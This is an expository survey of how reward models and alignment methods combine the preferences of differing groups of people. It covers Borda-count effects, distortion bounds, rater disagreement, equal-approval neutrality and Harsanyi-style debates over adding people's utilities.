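Xiong and Singh offer two goals for cases where no policy satisfies every group. The first, which they call consensus, minimises the distance to the set of outcomes that all groups would accept. The second squares each group's distance from its own target set, then combines the squares using group shares and a second exponent. A higher second exponent gives more weight to the group furthest from its target.

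The experiments used Llama 2 7B, now an old model, with two groups and two attributes at a time. The first group combined the attributes with p = 0.5, and the second required both to reach a minimum. For each pair of attributes, the researchers compared the consensus method with a variant of max-min training at five weight settings. The consensus method came closer to the target in three of the five settings for harmlessness and humour, and in four for harmlessness and helpfulness.

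The helpfulness test gives little evidence about conflict between groups, because adding the second group hardly changed the problem. The distances with two groups were almost identical to those in an earlier experiment with only the first group (0.230 and 0.229 in one setting, and 0.015 in both experiments in another). The humour test was harder for the method. At the most extreme weights, the distance rose from 0.335 to 0.408 and from 0.217 to 0.406.

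The required minimums also need scrutiny because they can shift influence between groups without changing any group's share. A group with a higher minimum is further from its target and can pull the policy harder in its direction. The paper suggests that people could supply the minimums or developers could tune them, and either choice can have this effect.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

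The experiments so far used estimated preferences. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on different parts of the data. Each person graded five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. A model without safety training wrote the responses, so that people would see some objectionable ones.

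Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who disagreed on 85 percent of the grades. Some of this disagreement was between groups. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. But members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

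Ali and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by fine-tuning seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with ratings from liberals than with ratings from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with ratings from White participants than with ratings from Black participants.

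The researchers then kept the full pool of raters and changed how they used the toxicity ratings. Training on all ratings, on the original five-point scale, lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning. A three-point scale lowered it by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. They also tried several ways of handling disagreement among raters. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, a majority vote by 0.158, using only the first rater's grade by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039.

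| Change in the training data | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Average rating instead of majority vote | 0.071 |
| All ratings instead of majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

In this study, how disagreements between raters were handled affected toxicity more than whether the raters were men or women. A developer who recruits a diverse group of raters and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of what the extra raters contributed.

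Some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Raters seldom agreed completely, so the unanimous set must have been much smaller, and the yes-or-no scale left out neutral ratings. But a majority vote and an average both reduce several ratings of a response to one, and the average still did considerably better. The average may keep information that a vote discards, such as how strongly the minority objected.

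Lower toxicity is also not a neutral measure of success. GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but the participants disagreed about what was toxic. People who found the original responses harmless might see little benefit in reducing toxicity further. The results show which choices change a model most according to GPT-4o-mini, and a different judge might rank those choices differently.

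### Counting approval from each side

Instead of adding up scores, a developer can ask people whether they find an answer acceptable. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes this for controversial political questions. Under this proposal, as many people as possible on each side should approve of an answer, and the approval rate should be the same for every side. Respondents judge whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, so they can approve of an answer they disagree with.

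Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. The proposal is partly a response to evidence that conversations with language models can shift people's voting intentions. Equal approval lets a model persuade people, as long as each side considers the answer fair. A model trained never to change anyone's mind might hide facts or argue against anyone who was about to change their mind for good reasons.

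Each side counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose 80 percent of one side and 60 percent of the other approve of the first answer, and 65 percent of each side approve of the second. The first answer has the higher mean approval, but the second wins under equal approval and under the max-min rule.

The two rules can give different results if a third answer gets 70 percent approval from one side and 66 percent from the other. Both sides like it better than the second answer, so max-min picks it, but strict equality excludes it. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which seems to allow the third answer. A developer would have to decide how much inequality to accept when it benefits both sides.

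Approval does not measure how strongly people feel. If the two groups in the painkiller example approve of any response they score at 6 or higher, both approve of R3, while only one group approves of R1 and only one approves of R2. If the threshold rises to 6.2, group B no longer approves of R3, and no response satisfies both groups. Raising a score that already meets the threshold, or lowering one already below it, has no effect, although people can still withhold approval strategically.

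Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in a user study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, with 7,434 participants and 208,152 evaluations of AI responses to controversial issues. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people judge it subjectively and because data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They say developers can only approximate it.

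Equal approval also requires someone to decide what the sides are. A survey of supporters and opponents of a policy can miss people who reject both positions, and people with an unusual view on one side may never approve of the responses. If the developer recognises either of these groups as a third side, its approval counts as much as that of each larger group.

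## Weights hidden in pairwise comparisons

Developers who train a reward model on pairwise comparisons don't specify group shares, but the fitted rewards still give some people more influence than others. An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that the usual method implicitly uses a voting rule close to one Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

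### How a fitted reward ranks responses

An earlier section used the Bradley-Terry model to infer one user's weights from that user's choices. Developers train ordinary reward models with the same formula, but they pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward r(y) to each response y, as if one person had made every choice. The model predicts how often y beats z from the gap r(y) − r(z), and training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

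With unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted reward for each response, the result ranks responses by Borda score, which is the share of comparisons a response wins. If every pair comes up equally often, adding up its win rates against the other responses gives the same ranking. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) makes the recorded choices more probable. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum of y's predicted win rates then equals the sum of its actual win rates, which is its Borda score.
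2. The predicted sum is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, if a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win.
3. The response with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher reward.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO also follows the Borda count.

Suppose group A makes up 60 percent of users in the painkiller example, and everyone always chooses the response with the higher weighted score for their group. R1 wins 60 percent of its comparisons with R2 and with R3, so its Borda score is 1.2. R2 wins 40 percent against each of the others and scores 0.8. R3 wins 40 percent against R1 and 60 percent against R2, so it scores 1.0. R3 comes second, although its mean weighted score of 6.3 is the lowest of the three.

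This is group A's ranking, and it would be the result whenever group A's share is above half. Group B's votes only narrow the gaps between the rewards. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for R1, 0 for R3 and −0.27 for R2. With these rewards, the predicted rate at which R1 wins is 63 percent against R2 and 57 percent against R3. The predictions don't all match the true rates, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all of them.

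With equal shares, all three responses have a Borda score of 1.0, while their mean weighted scores are 6.75, 6.80 and 6.28. The comparisons record which response each person prefers but not by how much. Suppose R1 left out a dangerous interaction, so that its caution score fell from 4 to 0. Group A would score it at 7.2 and group B at 2.7. With a 60/40 split between groups A and B, its mean would fall from 7.0 to 5.4, the lowest of the three. But group A would still rank it first and group B last, so the votes would not change and R1 would still have the highest Borda score.

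### Copies and majority votes

Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose the 60/40 pool gains a slightly worse version of R2, which everyone ranks just below the original. R2 wins every comparison with this copy, so its score rises from 0.8 to 1.8. R1 beats the copy only 60 percent of the time, so its score rises from 1.2 to 1.8. A second such copy puts R2 ahead by 2.8 to 2.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about R1 or R2. Copied attributes had a similar effect on the weighted score, but copied responses don't affect the mean weighted scores of R1 and R2.

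Language models tend to write many versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. A developer who uses it has to decide how to measure closeness.

Many developers also collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice for training. With a 60/40 split, group A then wins every pair, and group B loses even its influence on the gaps. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The toxicity study in the previous section found a similar loss from majority votes.

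### A unanimous preference reversed

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher Borda score, so a model that can set each response's reward separately ranks the pair correctly. Real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can reverse a unanimous preference when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights chosen to fit the comparisons.

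To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose three responses U, V and W have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of users rank them in the order U, V, W, and the rest rank them in reverse. The painkiller example had the same pattern of votes, so the best-fitting rewards are again 0.27 apart. The feature weights (0.27, 0) produce exactly these gaps.

Each response also has a near-copy. The copies of U and V are 0.01 lower on the first feature. The copy of W, called W′, has the features (−0.01, 0.005). The users' weights can be negative because these features are properties of the text and need not be desirable.

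| Weights | First feature | Second feature | Score of W′ minus score of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of users | 1 | 4 | +0.010 |
| 40 percent of users | −1 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Mean of the users' weights | 0.2 | 2.4 | +0.010 |
| Fitted to their comparisons | about 0.27 | about 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers W′ to W, but the fitted reward ranks W higher. Most comparisons are between responses that differ a lot, and these largely determine the weights. W′ and W differ so little that getting their order wrong barely affects the fit.

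Averaging known preference vectors can't produce this error. If x and y are the lists of attribute scores of two responses, and every user's vector w gives x the higher score, then

(mean of w) · (x − y) = mean of (w · (x − y)) > 0

because the mean of positive numbers is positive. The dot stands for the weighted sum. As before, this requires everyone to accept the same attribute scores.

Ge and colleagues show that the failure affects a wide family of training losses and every rule for linear rewards that uses only the majority's choice on each pair. They also design a rule that avoids it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy finds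 the same failure in richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm that produces fewer such violations than the usual fit.

These proofs show that the error can happen but don't estimate how often. Annotators are rarely unanimous, and the two options in the reversed pair are almost identical in this construction, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But every standard voting rule passes this test when it can return any ranking, so a developer can't assume that a reward model inherits the good properties of the Borda count.

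### How hesitation reveals intensity

Real people don't always choose the response they score higher, and their choices are less consistent when the two scores are close. Pooled comparisons therefore contain some information about how much people care. Suppose each member of the two groups chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the gap between their own weighted scores. The table lists the results for R1, R2 and R3, in that order.

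| Case | Mean weighted scores | Borda scores, people always pick their favourite | Borda scores, people hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 60/40 | 7.0, 6.6, 6.3 | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.21, 0.97, 0.82 |
| Shares 50/50 | 6.75, 6.80, 6.28 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.08, 1.10, 0.82 |
| Shares 60/40, R1 has caution 0 | 5.4, 6.6, 6.3 | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.91, 1.06, 1.03 |

When group members hesitate, the Borda scores rank the responses in the same order as the mean weighted scores in all three cases. Group A's members only slightly prefer R3 to R2, so they often pick R2, while group B's members rarely pick R3.

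Choices reveal less of this information as preferences get stronger. A gap of 2.3 points gives a 91 percent chance of choosing the better response, and a gap of 5.1 points raises that only to 99.4 percent. If the same people chose as decisively as they would with gaps five times larger, the R1 with caution 0 would return to first place with a Borda score of 1.19.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) expresses this as a hidden weight on each user. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. The fitted weight vector then points in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' own vectors. Each user's weight in this average is the mean of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the probability that the user picks the first response in a pair. The product is 0.25 for a pair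 on which the user is undecided, 0.09 if they are 90 percent sure and about 0.01 if they are 99 percent sure.

A user with stronger preferences has a longer vector, but the weight on that vector shrinks only about as fast as its length grows. The user's influence on the result therefore approaches a ceiling instead of zero, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that users with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a user who gives the feature a weight of 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence as a user who gives it a weight of 1. An ordinary average would give them ten times as much.

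A ceiling alone can produce bad outcomes. In another example, 70 percent of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30 percent lose 10. People lose 2.3 units on average, but the option still wins 51 percent of comparisons, and it would win a majority however large the loss to the 30 percent was.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 2 means that some population could have had twice the average welfare the method gives it.

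They assume that everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with each gap multiplied by a number that Halpern and colleagues write as η. The higher η is, the more decisively people choose. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

even with unlimited people. This is about 1.1 for η = 1 and 2.5 for η = 5. The hesitant users in the painkiller example have η = 10 once their scores are divided by 10, which gives a bound of 5.0.

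The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Take η = 10 and suppose that about 4.8 percent of people give one special response a score of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The majority is almost indifferent, so its members pick the special response over another 47.5 percent of the time. Adding the minority's votes makes every pair split 50/50. The special response has an average score of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of the others, but the comparisons don't reveal which response it is, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong.

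Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, without using a reward. The standard method does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move, its distortion grows at least in proportion to η, and Gölz and colleagues prove only that it stays below the square of the formula above. That square is 25 when η = 10.

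A good bound on average welfare doesn't protect any particular group. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning always gives R1 because R1 beats both other responses, so group B gets its least favourite response every time.

In practice, developers do limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, and under that limit the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with η. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this growth to cases where most comparisons involve a response that the policy hardly ever produces, so the rewards fit those comparisons well and the relevant ones badly. If the compared responses are drawn from the starting policy's own distribution, the standard method with capped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons on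 responses their own model is likely to write.

Actual losses may be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. Their method, which can serve different mixes to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It also extends the optimal bound to every group named in advance, even if the groups overlap.

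### Getting more from each person

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that needs no new data. The usual loss fits the reward to how often each response wins. Their sign estimator instead selects the reward whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices. It recovers the ranking by average welfare if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this condition, the response with the higher average score also wins more than half of the comparisons.

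In a test on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real people's survey answers, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from about 12 percent of pairs to 8 percent, even though the preferences weren't exactly symmetric. But it still chooses the harmful option in the example where 30 percent of people lose 10 units, because preferences in that population are far from symmetric and the harmful option wins most comparisons.

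Asking each person a second question adds information that no training loss can recover from single votes. If the two groups are the same size and everyone always picks the response they prefer, single votes on the painkiller responses look random. But if each person compares R1 with R2 and then R1 with R3, everyone in the two groups either picks R1 both times or rejects it both times, while people choosing at random would do so only half the time. To use this information, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person, and many datasets lack that record.

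Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this into a general result for users who score responses with a weighted sum of features. One comparison per person is enough to find the average preference vector, but not how much people differ. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of vectors. So does a single graded comparison, which asks whether the person strongly prefers one response, for almost any definition of "strongly". Knowing the distribution would let a developer apply a rule that gives more weight to badly served users, since such a rule depends on how scores are spread.

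These results assume that the developer can find a pair of responses to test any combination of features and can question a very large number of people. They also give every user's vector the same length, which treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall. The method can therefore find the average without measuring how strongly each user cares.

The lower bound from Gölz and colleagues holds even when each person makes several comparisons, for any voting rule that avoids responses that lose to every other response in a majority vote. Most respected rules avoid such responses, even though a small minority may badly need one of them.

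Some datasets already contain richer feedback. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites HelpSteer2-Preference, which tested training losses that account for how strongly annotators preferred a response. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking people to pick the best of three responses, and measuring how long people take to decide.

### The case for comparisons

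Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Ge and colleagues say that reporting exact values is cognitively demanding, and Halpern and colleagues note that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it. A person who can't say whether R1 deserves a 7 or an 8 may still know that they prefer it to R2.

Comparisons also don't need a common scale. If group B's members grade harshly or use a scale from 0 to 100, they still choose the same response from each pair. Marking every response down by 2 points, which helped group A under the max-min rule, doesn't affect comparisons either.

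People can still misreport their order of preference. In the 60/40 example with deterministic choices, group B can pretend to prefer R3 to R2. This raises R3's Borda score to 1.4, so it beats R1, which stays at 1.2. Group B gains from the lie because it scores R3 at 6.15 and R1 at 5.5.

Giving each comparison one vote, however strongly the person feels, can also be a deliberate choice. It prevents people from gaining influence by expressing stronger feelings than others, and many elections work this way. However, a mild preference of the majority can then outweigh serious harm to a minority.

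Calling this a loss of welfare assumes that one person's scores can be added to another's. Gölz and colleagues put everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, and someone who rejects that step has no reason to accept their measure of distortion. The unanimity failure and the effect of near-copies don't depend on that assumption, so they are reasons to change how developers fit rewards to comparisons, even for someone who thinks comparisons are the right data to collect.

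## The moral assumptions behind adding people's scores

Any weighted mean of people's scores lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. A developer who uses a weighted mean needs a reason to add gains and losses, and a way to tell how large each is for the person it affects. The best-known reason is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, but it doesn't explain how to compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss.

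### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices between prospects, in which each possible outcome has a probability. A language model's policy is a prospect in this sense, because it gives every response a probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three conditions, which in plain words are:

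1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse follows expected utility theory. This means that every outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the better prospect is always the one with the higher average utility.
2. The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

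Under these conditions, the overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum:

overall value = w1 U1 + w2 U2 + ... + wn Un + a constant

U1 to Un are the expected utilities of n people, and each weight belongs to a person instead of an attribute.

By the third condition, two prospects are equally good overall if each person has the same expected utility under both, so overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two prospects half and half averages each person's expected utility and, by the second condition, also averages the overall value. A formula for overall value that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

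Each form of the max-min rule breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Suppose the weighted scores in the painkiller example are utilities. If a developer takes the lowest of the groups' average scores, R1 gets 5.5, R2 gets 5.8 and a coin toss between them gets 6.65. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss can't be better than both of its outcomes, so this breaks the second condition. If the developer instead takes the lowest score for each response and then averages those scores, the coin toss gets 5.65 and ranks below R3, which gets 6.15. But both groups do better on average with the coin toss than with R3, so this breaks the third condition.

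The theorem doesn't fix the weights. A person's ranking of prospects stays the same if we multiply all their utilities by a positive number, so the scale is arbitrary. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Greaves accepts that, because the weights aren't fixed, Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of this view.

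Harsanyi had a second argument for equal weights. As the essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains, he imagined someone choosing for society with an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. A rational person in that position would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. But to calculate that average, they would have to know how being a member of group A who gets R1 compares with being a member of group B who gets R2. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would protect the worst-off position, which here would mean choosing R3.

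The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities (Pitis, 2023, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*). Suppose a developer plans to use R1 if an upcoming study clears the two painkillers and R2 if it doesn't, and the groups' scores don't depend on the result. Group A is 90 percent sure the study will clear them, so it expects a score of 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 5.8 = 7.78. Group B is 90 percent sure it won't, so it expects 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.57. Both groups would therefore prefer this plan to a new response that they each score at 7.5.

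But whatever the study finds, the mean score with equal shares will be 6.75 or 6.80, so adding the scores ranks the response that both groups reject higher. The groups agree on the plan only because they disagree about the facts. Pitis suggests that a developer could apply one set of probabilities to everybody's preferences. The theorem would then hold, but the developer would be overriding what some people believe.

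### Whether utility measures welfare

Utility in Harsanyi's sense comes from how a person ranks risky prospects. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it may not measure how well off the person is. Suppose a user finds a middling response exactly as good as a coin toss between the best response and the worst. If the best has utility 1 and the worst 0, the middling one has 0.5. But that figure may partly reflect a dislike of risk, and the middling response may provide only 40 percent of the best one's benefit. In that case, if replacing the worst response with the middling one lowered somebody else's utility and benefit by 0.45 each, the change would raise total utility but reduce total benefit.

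John Weymark later stated this objection formally. Sen and Weymark accept the mathematics, but they argue that a sum of utilities is a sum of well-being only if utility and well-being are the same quantity, and that the theorem does not show that they are. Harsanyi replied that anyone who ranks policies by a sum of utilities is a utilitarian in practice, and that refusing to call the numbers welfare only disguises this.

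Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be troubled by it. Before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning, because nobody had settled what makes one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi gave them such a meaning, so Greaves considers the dispute to be about words. On this view, the claim that the middling response provides 40 percent of the benefit has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way to measure benefit. Sen thought people could judge such things directly, and anyone who agrees with him will think the dispute is about more than words. John Broome and Mathias Risse gave a different reply. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their reply insufficient.

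Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit instead. In their simplest example, everyone's utility rises by t whenever they receive t more units of some good, so the good provides a scale for measuring them all. Their theory extends this to abstract goods. Under it, three methods are all sums of this kind, in different units: adding utilities as Harsanyi did, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying people's utilities together. This answers the objection that nothing justifies adding such numbers. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the numbers measure what people feel, and they say that choosing among the units takes further economic or moral arguments.

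The scores in the painkiller example are even further from welfare, because they come from grades and not from choices between prospects. Group A's average of 6.9 for the coin toss is an expected utility only if its members find the toss exactly as good as a guaranteed response that they score at 6.9. Someone who badly wants to avoid the worse answer would find the toss less good than that, and a developer can't tell from the preference vector whether the group's members feel this way.

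### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition. Suppose R1 and R2 are equally good overall. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as always giving R1. But if the model always gives R1, members of group B have no chance of getting their favourite, whereas the coin toss gives everybody what Diamond called a "fair shake".

One reply is to drop part of the second condition. *Fairness and risk attitudes* notes that people who side with Diamond usually give up State Dominance for the overall ranking. Roughly, this principle requires us to prefer an option that turns out at least as well whatever happens. Without it, the overall ranking can penalise inequality in people's expected results and can place the coin toss above either response.

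A defender of Harsanyi can instead count fairness as part of the outcome. Getting R1 after a fair draw is then a different outcome from getting R1 because the model never gives anything else. This saves the theorem, but a developer then has to know how the model chose a response before scoring it. It also makes the second condition hard to test, since a defender can explain away almost any apparent violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

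The objection matters less for someone who asks many minor questions. If a coin toss decides each answer, they get the kind they prefer about half the time, so giving people fair chances also gives them roughly equal results.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, you have to compare how much each friend would gain. Adding people's utilities requires the same kind of comparison, because the sum makes sense only if the utilities are in the same units.

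Many economists have denied that one person's gain can be compared with another's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that such comparisons have "no meaning". Harsanyi replied that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that if we knew enough about these, we could work out how much a given person would gain from something. In practice we have to guess, and we often guess wrong about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison still has a meaning. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy an obscure form of abstract art. A chatbot with users all over the world serves many people whose backgrounds differ greatly from its developers'.

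Switching to the max-min rule doesn't avoid the problem. That rule requires comparing levels, such as whether group B with R1, at 5.5, is worse off than group A with R2, at 5.8. Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts such comparisons, and also accepts that one person's gains can differ in size, has to accept comparisons of gains between people. If two people rise from the same low level to the same higher one, they gain the same amount, and that amount can serve as a common unit.

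### What "weights sum to 1" assumes

Requiring each person's weights to sum to 1 implies a comparison between people. If every attribute score rises by one point, everyone's weighted score rises by exactly one point, so the developer has assumed that everybody gains equally from the improvement. Someone with liver disease, for whom a bad answer about painkillers could be fatal, gets the same total weight as someone who is mildly curious, and their vectors don't show how much more the answer matters to the first person.

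A person's choices can't determine the scale of their scores either, if those choices show only which option the person prefers. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards doesn't change the best policy for that person but can change the best policy for the group.

In the painkiller example, the scores of R1 and R2 are close enough for the scale to decide which response wins. When groups A and B have equal shares, R1 beats R2 exactly when A gains more from R1 than B gains from R2.

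| How the developer scales the vectors | A's gain from R1 over R2 | B's gain from R2 over R1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 2.20 | 2.30 | R2 |
| All vectors have the same length | 2.67 | 3.02 | R2 |
| Each group's scores run from 0 to 1 over the three responses | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Weights sum to 1, then A's vector is doubled | 4.40 | 2.30 | R1 |

With the usual vectors, R2 wins only because group B's scores span 2.3 points and group A's span 2.2. If the developer rescales both spans to 1, the responses tie. Doubling A's vector makes R1 win, though each group still ranks the responses in the same order.

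*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives conditions that single out particular scales. The overall ranking must follow expected utility theory, respect unanimous preferences and stay the same if people swap preferences with one another. Two further conditions go back to Arrow. Preferences about unavailable options must not affect the ranking of the available ones, and removing an option must not change the ranking of the rest. No rule satisfies all five conditions, so the paper weakens one of Arrow's two at a time.

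If removing an option is allowed to change the ranking, the only rule left sets each person's worst available option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds the scores. This produces the tie in the table. If preferences about unavailable options are allowed to count, the only rule left rescales the same way over every conceivable option. Suppose these include a perfect response, scoring 10 on both attributes, and a worthless one, scoring 0 on both. Everyone whose weights sum to 1 gives these responses 10 and 0, so rescaling divides all scores by 10 and R2 still wins. Peitler and Schlag's conditions therefore support making weights sum to 1, provided that going from a worthless response to a perfect one is worth the same to everyone.

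An example by David Pearce shows why unavailable options can matter. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, while a fifth child dies under the first plan and lives under the second. If each child's scores run from 0 to 1 over these two plans, an extra toy counts as much as the fifth child's life, and the first plan wins by four to one. Adding imaginary plans in which one of the other children dies makes the extra toy worth only a tiny fraction of each child's scale, so the second plan wins.

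Rescaling over the available options also lets a response that nobody would choose reduce a group's influence. In the earlier example, the useless response R4 scores 1.6 for group A and 3.1 for group B. Adding it to the pool stretches A's range to 6.4 points and B's to 4.7. A's preference for R1 then shrinks to 0.34 on the new scale and B's preference for R2 to 0.49, so R2 wins. Group A loses influence because R4 is worse for it than for group B. Peitler and Schlag defend some dependence on the available options with an example from Sen, in which a polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but leaves the last one.

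Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid comparing intensities by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. One of their requirements is that if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too. The resulting rule averages how likely each person is to choose each option. If everyone always chooses their favourite, the rule is the random dictatorship described earlier, so doubling A's vector has no effect. But the rule ignores how much group B would lose from R1, and someone still has to decide the groups' shares.

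### The heart-transplant study

A recent study of transplant policy had to choose a scale before it could average real people's vectors. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. They wanted people to judge what the system should achieve, and left it to an algorithm to find the rules that achieve it. Each comparison showed two sets of results on six objectives, and the method needed about 40 comparisons per person to estimate their weights. These are the averages:

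| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients still waiting | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
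| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make them harder to match with a donor. Respondents varied widely in how much weight they gave these patients' transplant rate, so the mean weight of 0.10 describes few respondents well.

Zilberstein and colleagues' method scales each person's vector to length 1, so its squared entries sum to 1, and then takes the mean. They note that averaging requires a common scale and that vectors whose entries sum to 1 would also work. Both versions represent a person's priorities equally well, but the choice between them changes how much influence different people have.

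Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights are scaled to sum to 1, the second person's weights are 1/6 each, and the average weight on life years is 0.58. If each vector is instead scaled to Euclidean length 1, the second person's weights rise to about 0.41 each and sum to 2.45, while the first person's still sum to 1. After the average is rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on life years is 0.41.

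Equal length therefore favours people with broad concerns, while weights that sum to 1 favour people who concentrate on one thing. The painkiller example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Group A's vector is more lopsided than group B's, so equal length increases B's lead from 0.10 to 0.35 points.

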